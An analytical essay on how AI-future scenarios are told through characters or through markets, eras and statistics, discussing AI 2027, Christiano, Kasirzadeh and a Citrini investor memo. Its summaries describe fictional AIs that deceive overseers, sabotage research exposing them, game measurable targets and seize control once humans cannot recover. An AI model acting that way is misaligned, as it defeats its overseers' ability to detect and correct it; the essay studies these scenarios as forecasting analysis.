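# AI futures told through markets, institutions and statistics

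## What an AI future without a main character looks like

An AI scenario is a written account of how artificial intelligence might change the world over a period of years. Researchers and forecasters write scenarios to test their own assumptions and to give other people something definite to plan for or dispute. Many scenarios have an agent-centred plot, driven by the aims and choices of identifiable people, organisations or AI systems. For example, a company builds a machine that deceives its makers, and a president has to decide how to respond. Other scenarios rely on impersonal telling, in which the main subjects of the sentences are markets, institutions, periods or statistics. Typical sentences are "Wages fell as a share of national income" and "The industry consolidated."

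Writers usually describe an AI future impersonally when no single person, event or decision settles the outcome. For example, people might lose influence over the economy, culture and the state in small steps, without any takeover, a process known as gradual disempowerment. The writer then has to show what leads to what and where the danger lies without relying on a central character or decisive event. It is an open question whether readers can follow such an account as well as they follow a story about a laboratory and its creation.

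### A plot with a main character

The AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, by the forecasters Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean and the blogger Scott Alexander, in April 2025. Its plot is purely agent-centred. The central company is OpenBrain, a fictional American laboratory three to nine months ahead of its rivals. OpenBrain concentrates on AI that speeds up AI research, so each system helps to build the next. Agent-1 makes the company's algorithmic research 50% faster in early 2026. Agent-2 triples the pace in January 2027, and a month later Chinese spies steal it for DeepCent, a fictional Chinese competitor. Agent-3 can do any coding task the best human engineer can, but faster and more cheaply. By September, 300,000 copies of Agent-4 make a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week.

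Agent-4 is also misaligned, meaning its goals differ from the ones its developers wrote down. In the scenario, this happens because training mostly rewarded success at difficult tasks and could check honesty only in a narrow range of cases. Agent-4 ends up pursuing success, knowledge and influence, and treats the company's rules as a nuisance. It quietly sabotages research that might expose it and plans to make its successor loyal to itself. OpenBrain's safety researchers find only circumstantial evidence of this. In October 2027 a whistleblower leaks their memo to the *New York Times*, and a joint committee of company managers and government officials must decide whether to keep using Agent-4 while DeepCent is only two months behind.

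The scenario has two endings, depending on that decision. In the AI Futures Project's race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. Agent-4 designs Agent-5, which wins the trust of officials, and December 2027 is probably the last month when people could have kept control. Robot factories spread, the American and Chinese systems merge under a sham peace treaty, and in mid-2030 the merged AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons. In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 against continuing. Researchers cut the link that copies of Agent-4 use to coordinate, catch them in contradictory lies and shut the system down. They then build a new line of AI systems, beginning with one whose reasoning they can read in English. Humanity survives, though a small committee holds enormous power.

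The authors' timelines have moved later, then earlier, since publication. At publication they thought 2027 was the most likely year, but their medians, the dates by which they gave even odds, were later. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, his launch post, Alexander answered "Sort of no" to the question of whether the team really expected such speed. Kokotajlo's median for AI that matches top human experts at virtually every cognitive task was 2028 at publication and later moved to 2030, according to Lifland in a podcast interview, AXRP's *50* (2026). In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo brought forward his median for an "automated coder", an AI that a company would rather keep than all its human software engineers, from late 2029 to mid-2028.

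The team has also graded the scenario against events. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress was running at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace. By August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) put the figure at 70–90%. By 10 November the gap had closed. The evaluation group METR had estimated that the AI company Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, mostly because of help from AI itself. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that this acceleration was five months ahead of *AI 2027*. They all now expect an AI that can replace a company's human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows the work. The scenario places that milestone in August 2027.

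### The same months without characters

In the original, the summer of 2027 is full of people and named machines. OpenBrain's researchers go to bed and wake to another week's worth of progress. Rival companies lobby for regulation, and OpenBrain answers their new products by releasing a cheap version of Agent-3. The President wonders whether the AIs are flattering him as politicians do. The following lines are an illustration, not a quotation, of how June to August might read in impersonal form:

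> Between June and August 2027, the speedup that AI gave to AI research rose from tenfold to twenty-fivefold in the United States and reached about tenfold in China. Cheap AI workers came onto the open market in July. Companies almost stopped hiring new programmers, investors moved money into firms that used AI, and share prices entered a historic boom. American companies held 70% of the world's AI computing power and China held 10%, and tighter export controls made the gap in capability more likely to widen. AI remained unpopular, and the government responded with retraining schemes and unemployment insurance while research continued at full speed.

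The passage describes the same events with different grammatical subjects, and some of what it leaves out would be easy to restore. Cheap AI workers reached the market because OpenBrain was responding to its competitors, and adding the phrase "competition among suppliers" would give that cause without naming anyone. The President's suspicion is harder to include because it concerns a hidden aim, which none of the quantities in the passage would show.

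The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* illustrates the difficulty. It describes the economy of 2028 in almost identical sentences in both endings: people lose their jobs but are happy to be replaced, growth is "stratospheric", and tax revenues rise equally fast. Only the name of the AI managing the transition changes. In one ending, that AI's successor exterminates humanity two years later, while in the other people live. Output, employment and tax revenue are totals across many actors, and a reader who had only these totals could not tell the endings apart. Other figures might have helped somewhat. For instance, the rate at which officials overrule AI advice would have shown how much depended on the advice being honest, but not whether it was honest.

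Writers who do without a main character use four devices. They divide gradual change into distinct, named eras or phases. They tell the story through a trend dashboard, which is a set of indicators reported at successive dates. They give shares of economic activity, such as the percentage of national income that goes to workers, so readers can see one group's share shrink as another's grows, even while both groups get richer. They also make institutions such as markets, companies or states the actors, in both the sentences and the plot, in place of a person.

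None of these is unique to impersonal writing. *AI 2027* has dated chapters and a panel of "key metrics" for 2026, which puts global capital spending on AI at $1 trillion and AI's share of American power capacity at 2.5%. Those figures are background detail, but an impersonal account has to tell its story through figures like them.

### Why many actors invite impersonal telling

A multipolar world has many competing AI systems or owners, none of them dominant. Alignment Forum's *Multipolar Scenarios* defines a multipolar scenario as one where no single AI or agent takes over the world, and credits the idea to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (Takahashi, 2023) distinguishes a multipolar scenario from an ecosystem scenario. In the multipolar scenario, treaties, politics or dealings among the AI systems stop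 any one of them from gaining a decisive advantage, although one might still gain it later. In the ecosystem scenario, limits on what AI can do rule out such an advantage, and a great many systems come to depend on one another while human activity comes to depend on them. Nobody can then shut down the ecosystem, just as nobody can shut down the internet or the power grids today.

An ecosystem has no off switch, so a story about one can't build to a vote on whether to switch off the machine, which is a natural climax. A writer can also follow one laboratory through its meetings, but not ten thousand firms that each adopt AI for their own reasons. A close portrait of three of those firms would mislead if the outcome depends on the total, so the writer adds the firms up or treats the industry as one actor. The industry is also a steadier subject than a single firm, because it persists when one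 firm fails and another takes its customers.

*AI 2027* has a single leading company partly because of when it was written. Lifland told AXRP that OpenAI seemed to be ahead when drafting began in early 2024, and the team projected that lead forward. The field looked closer by the time of publication, but they left the lead in place because changing it would have affected the whole scenario. He now thinks a close race is more likely. He expects that such a race would narrow the gap between what companies have in private and what the public sees, lead to a wider mix of AI goals, and create more centres of power able to check one another. He also thinks that companies that distrust each other might race harder.

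A disagreement about speed underlies this. Lifland argued that if AI goes from automating programming to far surpassing human experts within a year or two, there may be a moment when a few actors can determine everything afterwards, so that however many AIs exist later, it all "flowed through this one choice". In that case, an agent-centred plot describes the world accurately. If the transition takes much longer, there may be no such moment. Lifland's median for the transition is two years, but he gives about a one-in-five chance that it takes ten or more, and he concedes that slower cases are in some ways harder to analyse. The choice of narrative form therefore implies a forecast about speed, which readers may absorb without noticing.

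However, the number of actors does not determine how a scenario is told. Lifland mentioned a scenario by Steven Veld in which several superhuman AIs compete for control, so its multipolar world has a cast of characters. The illustration above is about a single dominant laboratory, but it is told as if nobody in particular were in charge.

### Two tests of clarity

A fair comparison of the two kinds of account needs a standard that does not favour either in advance. An account is clear about causation if a reader can say what causes what, through which steps, and what would change if one factor were absent. It is clear about risk if a reader can say what the harm is, how likely it is, when it becomes hard to reverse, and who could act.

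There is a practical reason for the requirement to say what would change. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) argue that decision-makers have made little use of forecasts partly because forecasts do not show how decisions affect outcomes. An official who knows that an event has a 20% chance of happening still knows little about whether a given policy would alter that chance. It is just as easy to neglect the question of who could act. In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) compared three manifesto-style texts on AI: a warning of extinction from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a call for faster progress by the investor Marc Andreessen, and a statement by the DAIR institute, which concentrates on present harms. One of their four points of comparison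 was how much room each text leaves for human agency. They conclude that the wider narratives behind all three tend to present the course of technology as already set, which narrows the range of policies that seem worth considering. Even a story with heroes and villains, then, may not show readers who could act.

*AI 2027* does well on most of this. The harm is extinction, the point of no return is dated to the month, and the people who could act form one small group. It does worse on likelihood, because a plot shows whether an event happens but not how probable it is. Lifland thinks many of the details are individually improbable, and he put the chance of AIs having the particular goals in the scenario at perhaps 10 or 20%. On causation, the two endings give an explicit comparison, in which humanity survives if the vote goes the other way. But the team also tried to write a good ending that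 would hold up even if a pause of two or three months were too short to make AI safe, and could not find one that seemed realistic. So by their own account, the vote would not be enough without a good deal of luck, which is a weaker causal claim than the two endings suggest.

Clarity in this sense, truth and persuasiveness are separate qualities. Lifland said that a scenario feels more pressing and real to readers than an abstract argument does, and that effect does not depend on the scenario being right. He also described a trade-off between vague statements, which are more likely to come true, and detailed ones, which give readers something to examine. The mid-2026 chapter of *AI 2027*, "China Wakes Up", is clear but fared poorly as a forecast. In it, the fear of falling behind leads the General Secretary to begin nationalising AI research and to send most new chips to a single site beside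 a nuclear power plant. A reader could pass both tests on this chapter. But in their August 2026 review, Lifland and colleagues judged it more of a miss, since they had seen no sign that China's leaders had merged the country's AI projects or given heavy priority to acquiring computing power.

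## Eras and phases: dividing gradual change into periods

Periodisation means dividing history into named stretches of time, such as the Middle Ages or the Industrial Revolution. *AI 2027* uses single events, such as a committee vote, to show change. A scenario told in periods instead groups several years under one name and describes their shared character, and readers learn what has changed by comparing one period with the next.

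Dividing gradual change into periods suits a narrator who looks back. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) places its narrator in 2040, when AI assistants and networked household devices run much of daily life. Criminals had been breaking into smart mirrors and refrigerators for years, and each breach had seemed isolated, but from 2040 the narrator can see a pattern. In *What 2026 looks like*, Kokotajlo (2021) worked forwards instead. He wrote a history of 2022, assumed it had happened, wrote 2023 on that basis, and continued year by year. His boundaries are steps in a forecasting method, so a reader has no reason to look for a cause at each one.

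Naming an era implies that the years in it belong together and that something ended it. *A History of the Future, 2025-2040* (L Rudolf L, 2025) begins with an era from 2019 to 2023, when AI improved mainly because companies used more computing power and data for pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns to predict text. In 2024 OpenAI released o1, and companies turned to reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for reaching correct answers. The boundary marks a change in what drove progress, so a shortage of problems with checkable answers would have mattered little before 2024 and a great deal afterwards.

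### One process, three eras

Other boundaries mark no such change. Suppose AI does 1% of some activity, such as translating documents, and the ratio of AI work to human work doubles every year. At the start, AI does 1 unit of work for every 99 that humans do. After n years it does 2ⁿ units for every 99, so its share of the total is 2ⁿ ÷ (99 + 2ⁿ).

| Year | AI work per 99 units of human work | AI's share |
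|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1% |
| 3 | 8 | 7% |
| 5 | 32 | 24% |
| 7 | 128 | 56% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 91% |

A writer might call the first five years the Age of Assistants, the next two the Great Handover, and the rest the Automated Era. The names would fit how each period felt to translators, especially as people tend to underestimate exponential growth, but no event in year five or year seven separates the periods. AI's share of the work rises fastest in the middle because there is little AI work to double at first and little human work left to displace at the end. Anyone who wanted to prevent the Great Handover would have had to slow the doubling, which was just as fast in year one.

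A real change of cause is easier to see in the ratio than in the share. In this example, the ratio is a straight line on a logarithmic scale. A bend would suggest a new cause, such as a law, a better model or a shortage of chips. A straight line is weaker evidence that nothing new has happened, because cheaper AI and stricter rules might cancel each other out. A boundary can also matter for its effects, even when the cause stays the same. For instance, translators might lose the power to strike effectively at about the time AI starts doing more than half of the work.

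### What changes at the boundary

*A 2032 Takeoff Story* (2025), by a forecaster who signs as Romeo, names two eras after the yearly revenue of AI companies as a percentage of world output: "The 1% AI Economy", from 2028 to 2030, and "The 10% AI Economy", from 2030 to 2032. Revenue approaches $100 billion in early 2026, passes $1 trillion in late 2028 and passes $10 trillion in late 2032. The first tenfold increase takes about two and a half years and the second about four, so revenue doubles roughly every nine months at first and every fourteen or fifteen months later. The "10%" is measured against the world economy of 2024. As a share of the output that Romeo projects for 2032, the figure is between 5% and 6%.

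The industry grows for different reasons at different points in the scenario, but the era names do not convey them, and the percentages show only how large the industry has become. In 2027 companies with more users collect more data, which they use to build better products and attract more users. In 2028 a new design lets models work through several steps of thought without writing them down, which makes them more reliable and takes revenue past the 1% mark. In 2030 companies learn to coordinate up to 100 AI agents on one task.

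L Rudolf L divides the future into 2025–2027, 2027–2030 and 2030–2040. Little changes at the first boundary, since the AI of 2027 is a more reliable version of the AI of 2026. A more useful division is within the second period, between "Economy 2.0" and "Economy 3.0". Economy 2.0 consists of fixed chains of instructions to language models, which automate routine office work. Economy 3.0 consists of AI agents that plan and act for themselves. Economy 2.0 delays Economy 3.0 because it has already taken over much of the work that companies would have bought agents to do.

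The 2030s, by contrast, form a single period even though the process speeds up within it. Robots do the work of about 1 billion people in 2035, 3 billion in 2036, 15 billion in 2037, 90 billion in 2038, 600 billion in 2039 and 4.5 trillion in 2040. The growth factor itself rises each year, from three to five, six, nearly seven and then seven and a half. Scarce resources hold growth back in 2036, and after that robots increasingly mine the metal and build the factories for more robots. A new era could naturally have begun with that shift, but no heading marks one.

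Readers filled such gaps in their comments on the scenario. One thought that AI progress mysteriously slowed around 2030. L Rudolf L replied that AI kept getting more intelligent, but a lack of intelligence no longer held back the rest of the economy, so people stopped noticing. Another commenter inferred that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had in effect replaced the American government. L Rudolf L expected politicians to prevent that, and pointed out that the chapters on the mid and late 2030s do not mention companies. The main subjects had changed from firms to states, elites and robots, with no account of what became of the firms.

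### Where reversal becomes hard

The translation example also shows why the end of an era need not be a point of no return. Suppose that human work stays at 99 units and that society could tolerate losing at most half of its AI translation. Switching off that half would put humans back in the majority at any time up to about seven and a half years. If society could tolerate losing only a tenth, the deadline would come about ten months earlier. The deadline depends on how much disruption people can tolerate as well as on the curve, and neither deadline falls at the start of an era.

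*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) describes a loss of control in two parts, without dates. In the first, AI makes institutions much better at reaching goals that are easy to measure, such as fewer reported crimes, than goals that are hard to measure, such as actual safety. The police eventually improve their figures by hiding failures and suppressing complaints. For a while people notice such problems and correct them with better measures and new restrictions. As the system becomes more complex, correcting it becomes too difficult for human reasoning, so people automate the correction, which again pursues something easy to measure. This is a real change of cause, because human judgement no longer restrains the process, but Christiano marks it only with phrases such as "for a while" and "eventually".

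He also doubts that there will be a single moment when people agree that things have gone wrong. People do get richer for a time, and reasonable observers disagree about whether the AI systems' purposes are worse than those of shareholders or corrupt officials. A state that slows down falls behind economically and militarily, so changing course becomes difficult before people can agree that it is necessary.

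The second part has a sharper boundary. Training may produce AI systems that seek influence and behave well because good behaviour earns it. They have reason to keep cooperating as long as people could recover from a widespread failure of automation. Once people could no longer recover, the systems would gain more by securing influence in the aftermath. Even if dependence on AI grew at a constant rate, like the ratio in the translation example, the systems' behaviour would change abruptly. Christiano expects the collapse to come during a war, natural disaster or cyberattack, when society is least able to recover. He adds that people who are good at stopping small failures may never see a medium-sized one that would warn them.

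Christiano's impersonal wording may have obscured the danger, even for readers who followed his explanation of the causes. One commenter argued that phrasing like his leads readers to think that no robot armies seize control, when any conflict would involve military force that humans could not overcome. The commenter cited a Vox article by Dylan Matthews, which described the first part of Christiano's account as a future of human irrelevance, not exactly extinction. Christiano does mention military leaders whose orders are not followed, but only near the end, as an example of losing control without an overt catastrophe.

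Kasirzadeh places the boundary at a threshold. In her accumulative hypothesis, many smaller disruptions weaken society's ability to recover until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse. She contrasts this with the conventional view that an existential catastrophe is one abrupt, decisive event. She draws the accumulative path as a zigzag, with partial recoveries along a worsening trend. Society can absorb a modest shock before the threshold, but after it a shock of the same size spreads from one system to the next, as the failure of one power station can spread through a grid. Because damage has accumulated, a small trigger is enough to set off the collapse and determines when it happens.

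This gives the boundary a clear causal meaning but does not locate it. Kasirzadeh leaves the value of the threshold to other work and suggests that experts could set it using past trends, risk assessments and regular monitoring. The order of events in her 2040 scenario doesn't locate it either, because she arranges them by type of harm: manipulation, insecurity, surveillance, economic instability and loss of rights. In the scenario, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, but she doesn't say whether the threshold was above or below that level.

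If Kasirzadeh is right, officials could track how long power grids, markets and public trust take to recover from each disruption, and treat slower recovery as a warning. Christiano's first part gives a reason to distrust these figures, since AI systems that pursue good numbers might improve the reported recovery times without making anything more resilient. Society could then cross the threshold while every indicator looked healthy. Officials would need at least some measures that the AI systems could not manipulate.

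In L Rudolf L's scenario, different groups lose control at different times. Around 2030, humans still make the real strategic decisions in companies and governments. By the mid-2030s, cheap military robots and AI surveillance have removed the threat of rebellion in many developing countries, depriving citizens of a last means of pressure. By 2040, even the robots' nominal owners no longer understand what the robots are doing, and AI bureaucracies have probably become impossible to dismantle. The scenario gives no date for the point of no return, and any single date would be misleading, because a dictator could still choose to change course years after the population had lost the power to force a change.

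Romeo stops dividing the story into periods when the greatest danger arrives. AI companies fully automate their coding by January 2033, which the *AI 2027* forecasters now expect to happen years earlier. The story then splits into two branches. In the first, a company discovers algorithms about 1,000 times more data-efficient than earlier ones. Its leaders spend two months working out how to make the next system love humans, then start training because they fear that rivals have caught up. The system's affection fades, and it eventually destroys humanity's home. In the second, AI learns more slowly, from use, and China's advantage in making robots and chips is decisive. The scenario therefore avoids a climax only until 2033, and in the first branch the outcome depends on a choice by identifiable people.

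### Lags and inevitability

Periods are most useful when a cause takes years to have its effect. In Romeo's second branch, China wins in 2035 partly because its government triples yearly subsidies for domestic chipmaking to $120 billion in late 2026. Chinese companies can mass-produce chips with an older printing technology in 2027 and with the most advanced kind in 2031. By early 2034 China makes more AI computing power than the West. A story about only the leaders of 2034 would leave out the decision that gave them their advantage. Romeo now thinks the chipmaking dates are probably too early, but later dates would still leave a lag between the subsidies and their effect.

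L Rudolf L uses periods to show delays of other kinds. In the scenario, companies almost stop hiring software engineers in 2026 but are slow to dismiss existing ones, so young people looking for a first job suffer before established workers. By about 2030 AI has made it fast and cheap to design promising drugs, but the rules for clinical trials delay the biotechnology revolution until late in the decade. Historians such as Fernand Braudel have similarly used different time scales for slow change and quick events. An account in which everything changed at the same speed would miss the years when a technology exists but hasn't yet affected most people.

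A narrator looking back from 2040 can make the outcome seem inevitable, because they naturally select the developments that led there and pass over those that came to nothing. Names can strengthen this impression, since a "10% economy" sounds like the next step after a "1% economy". In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that gradual scenarios such as Kasirzadeh's include feedback that worsens the risks but none that restrains them.

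The other scenarios do include resistance. L Rudolf L has the European Union require human involvement in many corporate and government tasks, while India, Bangladesh and Brazil ban robots and neural networks. Christiano allows for states that "really put on the brakes". None of this resistance changes the world's overall direction. That forecast may be sound, since whoever slows down falls behind competitors, but readers can judge it only if they know how much resistance would have been needed to change that direction, and when.

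In the translation example, suppose that a law lengthens the doubling time from one year to two. If the law takes effect in year three, AI does 48% of the work in year ten instead of 91%. If it takes effect in year seven, AI does 79%.

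## Dashboards and shares: telling the story in figures

A scenario divided into eras gives readers a few broad comparisons, while a trend dashboard shows roughly when each indicator turned. Citrini Research's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026) tells almost its whole story through such a dashboard. Citrini, a small investment research firm, published it on 22 February 2026 as a memo to investors dated 30 June 2028. The firm presents it as a scenario rather than a prediction, so its numbers are evidence about storytelling, not about the economy.

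The memo opens with a data release showing that American unemployment has reached 10.2%, 0.3 percentage points worse than forecasters expected. Share prices have fallen 2% on the news, and the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, is 38% below its October 2026 peak. The rest of the memo explains how the economy reached this point. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) reports that actual share prices also dipped in the week the memo was published, perhaps partly because of it. The trading firm Citadel Securities published a rebuttal, which Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*.

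### A plot made of headlines

Nine invented headlines divide the text. Citrini attributes them to real sources such as Bloomberg, Reuters and the Department of Labor. They appear in this order:

| Subject | Date | News |
|---|---|---|
| ServiceNow, a business software company | October 2026 | Growth in new contracts slows from 23% to 14% |
| Mastercard | April 2027 | Growth in purchases slows from 5.9% to 3.4% |
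| Job openings | October 2026 | Fewer than 5.5 million |
| Online job adverts | November–December 2026 | Sharp falls in software, finance and consulting |
| New claims for unemployment benefit | Third quarter of 2027 | 487,000, the most since April 2020 |
| Moody's, a credit rating agency | April 2027 | Downgrade of $18 billion of software companies' debt |
| Zendesk, a customer service software company | September 2027 | Its $5 billion loan is valued at 58 cents on the dollar |
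| Insurance regulators | November 2027 | Tighter rules on life insurers' private loans |
| House prices | June 2028 | Down 11% in a year in San Francisco |

The dates jump backwards twice because Citrini arranged the headlines in causal order. Trouble starts in software, spreads to payments and jobs, and then reaches lenders and homeowners. A reader who doesn't check the dates will probably take each headline as a result of the one before.

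The headlines about Moody's and Zendesk name AI as the cause, but those about job openings and benefit claims give only a number and a comparison, which would also fit a different cause. In the memo, the economy has already shrunk for two quarters by the second quarter of 2027, and benefit claims surge in the third quarter. A reader could conclude from the dates alone that an ordinary recession caused the layoffs.

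Openings for office jobs collapse in late 2026, while openings in construction, healthcare and the trades stay fairly steady. This difference, which the total number of openings could not show, is the better evidence that AI is the cause. Citrini argues that a normal recession hits both groups roughly in proportion to their size.

### The loop and its missing brake

The causal core of the memo is a loop:

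1. AI gets better and cheaper.
2. Companies cut office staff and spend part of the savings on AI.
3. People who have lost their jobs, or are afraid of losing them, spend less.
4. Companies that sell to consumers make thinner profits.
5. To protect those profits, they buy more AI and cut more staff, while AI continues to improve.

Citrini calls this a "negative feedback loop" because its effects are bad. Engineers would call it positive feedback, since each round strengthens the next.

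Recessions usually correct themselves. For example, when builders have put up too many houses, they stop building, interest rates fall, and construction eventually recovers. Citrini argues that weak sales can instead give companies more reason to buy AI, because replacing employees with it cuts costs. In its example, a company that used to spend $100 million a year on employees and $5 million on AI now spends $70 million and $20 million. Its AI budget has quadrupled, but its total costs have fallen from $105 million to $90 million. Chipmakers can therefore report record sales while the economy shrinks.

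ServiceNow shows how the loop passes from one company to another. It charges per user, so customers who cut 15% of their staff also cancel 15% of their licences. ServiceNow then cuts its own staff and spends the savings on AI.

The memo's figures only partly support the third step. In the memo, office workers make up half of employment and account for about 75% of discretionary spending, and a 2% fall in their employment cuts that spending by 3–4%. But if 2% of office workers, with average spending habits for the group, stopped all discretionary spending, the total would fall by only 1.5%. The rest, at least half of the fall, has to come from unusually high spenders losing their jobs, from workers who keep their jobs but cut back out of fear, or from knock-on effects. Citrini mentions the first two but gives no figures for how much each contributes.

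The loop also depends on what happens to the money that workers no longer receive. Citrini points out that machines buy no discretionary goods, but their owners do. In the "Transformation Economy" scenario of the British Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), unemployment and falling wages reduce consumer demand so much that they cancel almost all the growth expected from AI, and profits leaving Britain reduce growth further. In the report's "Take-Off" scenario, unemployment is higher still, but luxury spending and an investment boom keep the economy growing as fast as it did after the Second World War. Figures for jobs and wages would look bad in both scenarios, so a reader would also need to know what the owners of AI do with their income.

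Citrini's memo traces the lost revenue through the economy in detail but covers only briefly what households save, which is another possible brake on the downturn. In the memo, AI shopping agents cut the commission paid to a homebuyer's agent from 2.5–3% of the price to under 1%, and they find cheaper insurance every year. These savings leave households with more to spend elsewhere.

### How the loop reaches lenders and homeowners

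The second half of the memo is about debt. Private credit (loans from investment funds instead of banks) grew from under $1 trillion in 2015 to over $2.5 trillion by 2026. Much of it went to software companies because lenders assumed their customers would keep renewing. In the memo, AI agents take over the customer service work that Zendesk's software used to organise, so Zendesk's revenue falls and the company breaches the terms of its loan.

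Such losses should be survivable, because investors in these funds can't withdraw their money for seven to ten years. However, the large fund managers have bought life insurance companies and invested policyholders' retirement savings in the same loans. When the loans go bad, regulators require the insurers to hold more capital against them. The insurers must then raise money or sell assets in a market where both are already getting harder.

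Mortgages are a larger worry, at about $13 trillion. Lenders had assumed that borrowers would earn roughly the same income for up to thirty years. Unlike many of the loans in 2008, which had been bad from the start, the loans in the memo went to people with excellent credit records and became risky only when office salaries fell. As house prices fall and banks lend less, households cut their spending further, which strengthens the third step of the loop.

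The mortgage market has not cracked when the memo ends. The stock market crashes in November 2027, but this only speeds up a process already under way, and no single event settles the outcome. Citrini calls Mastercard's results for early 2027 "the point of no return", but the memo doesn't show why the wider crisis couldn't be stopped after that. The phrase makes sense only for the card business, which loses fees as AI agents switch to cheaper ways of paying.

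### One product manager

Citrini interrupts the statistics a few times with stories about individuals. The most developed is about a friend of the firm who earned $180,000 a year as a senior product manager at Salesforce. She loses her job in the third round of layoffs, searches for six months and becomes an Uber driver, earning $45,000. Citrini then says her story matters less than the arithmetic, and asks readers to multiply it by "a few hundred thousand workers across every major metro".

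In the example, an office worker who loses her well-paid job to AI and becomes a driver spends less and competes with existing drivers, whose pay falls too. In this way, losses among well-paid office workers could reach people whom AI hasn't replaced.

The multiplication is less convincing. If 300,000 people each lost $135,000 a year, the total would be about $40 billion, less than 0.2% of American output. That would not produce 10.2% unemployment. Citrini may mean a few hundred thousand people in each city, a very different claim. Readers need the number of cases to judge how much a cause matters, even if a single case can show how it works.

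### What labour's share can show

In the memo, labour's share of American GDP fell from 64% in 1974 to 56% in 2024, and then falls to 46% by 2028. A share can fall even while workers' income rises, if everyone else's rises faster, so the drop to 46% doesn't necessarily mean that workers lost almost a fifth of their income.

Labour income equals labour's share multiplied by GDP. If that share falls from 56% in 2024 to 46% in 2028, GDP must grow by about 22% over the four years (56 ÷ 46 ≈ 1.22), or 5% a year, to keep labour income level. If GDP grows faster, workers as a group earn more in 2028 than in 2024. The table sets GDP in 2024 at 100, of which labour received 56 and everyone else 44.

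| GDP growth per year | GDP in 2028 | Labour income | Other income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 46 (−18%) | 54 (+23%) |
| 2% | 108 | 50 (−11%) | 58 (+33%) |
| 5% | 122 | 56 (0%) | 66 (+49%) |
| 8% | 136 | 63 (+12%) | 73 (+67%) |

A reader needs growth after inflation to know whether workers can buy more. Even an inflation-adjusted total would not show how many people shared it or how evenly.

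The workers in Citrini's memo are poorer. The economy there is in recession by the second quarter of 2027, so real GDP would have had to grow by about 8% a year until then to reach the 22% mark. The memo also describes falling real wages and rising unemployment, which show the harm more directly than the share does.

The share is more useful for showing who depends on whom. The American government raises much of its revenue from wages, and in the memo its receipts are 12% below the official projection in early 2028. Relative income also affects who can outbid others for houses or pay for political campaigns. In the last row of the table, workers are 12% richer but the other recipients of income are 67% richer, so workers could lose influence even though their income has risen.

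A falling national share can also have two different causes. Each industry has its own labour share and a weight, which is the industry's part of GDP. The national share is the weighted average of the industries' shares, and its change is the sum, over all industries, of two terms:

> (average weight × change in labour share) + (average labour share × change in weight)

The averages are taken between the start and the end of the period. The first term measures change within industries, and the second measures growth in some industries relative to others.

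Suppose that services make up 80% of GDP and pay 62% of their income to workers, while computing makes up 20% and pays 32%. The national labour share is then 56%. It would fall to 46% if service companies replaced staff until their own labour share was 49.5%, or if computing grew to 53% of GDP and neither industry changed how it divided its income. In the second case, service workers might keep their jobs and pay. A law against layoffs might slow the first change but would do little about the second.

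In Citrini's example of the company that buys AI, labour's share falls both because the company pays out less of its income in wages and because income moves to the AI supplier. Suppose the company's sales stay at $120 million and, for simplicity, the supplier pays no wages and buys nothing from other firms. Before the change, the company adds $115 million to GDP and the supplier adds $5 million. Afterwards, they add $100 million and $20 million. Total output stays at $120 million, but wages fall from $100 million to $70 million, so labour's share falls from 83% to 58%. Lower wage payments as a share of the company's income account for about 15 of those 25 percentage points, and the movement of income to the supplier accounts for the other 10. The memo gives only the national share, so readers cannot tell how much each change contributes to the fall.

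### Figures that arrive late

Some indicators in the memo change long after the events that caused them. Office workers who lose their jobs live on savings for two or three quarters, so their spending looks normal at first. Homeowners keep paying their mortgages by cutting other spending and emptying retirement accounts, so withdrawals and credit card debt rise before missed payments do. When missed payments rise in San Francisco, Seattle, Manhattan and Austin in 2028, the national average is still within its usual range.

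Other figures are late because somebody has a reason to delay them. In the memo, fund managers value their own software loans and lower the value gradually, from 100 cents on the dollar to 92 and then 85. The stock prices of comparable companies already imply that the loans are worth about 50. A chart of the managers' figures would show a mild decline followed by a sudden collapse, although most of the loss happened earlier.

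Share prices mislead in the opposite direction. The first layoffs raise profits, so the stock market climbs through most of 2026. Productivity and GDP look strong too. Citrini's invented commentators use the term "Ghost GDP" for output that appears in the national accounts but does not reach households as income. A dashboard with only these indicators would have shown a boom until the damage was well advanced.

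Publishing a figure can also change what happens next, because the date investors learn of a loss can matter as much as the date it occurs. When Moody's warns that it may downgrade Athene, a life insurer, shares in Athene's owner Apollo fall 22% in two days. Athene's losses already existed, but investors had not yet acted on them.

These delays make Citrini's remark that "the real villain is time" more concrete. Citrini means that AI improves faster than governments respond. Politicians in the memo are debating payments to displaced workers, funded partly by a tax on AI computing, and a public claim on AI profits. Citrini never shows what would have happened if either proposal had passed sooner. The loop suggests that the payments would weaken its third step. They would work best before workers' savings ran out, which gives a government two or three quarters. Spending figures look normal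 during those quarters, so officials would have to act on other data, such as benefit claims or retirement withdrawals.

### Checking the memo's figures for 2026

The story starts in 2026, so readers can compare its early figures with official statistics if the definitions match. Citrini describes output per hour rising at rates unseen since the 1950s, but does not give the rate or the period it covers. Quarterly productivity growth swings much more than annual growth, so one strong quarter would not confirm the boom.

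The memo gives no unemployment rate for 2026, but its October headline that year gives just under 5.5 million job openings and about 1.7 unemployed people per opening. These figures imply about 9.3 million unemployed people, or roughly 5.5% of the American labour force. This is the rate to compare with official unemployment in the autumn of 2026, since the memo's 10.2% is for June 2028.

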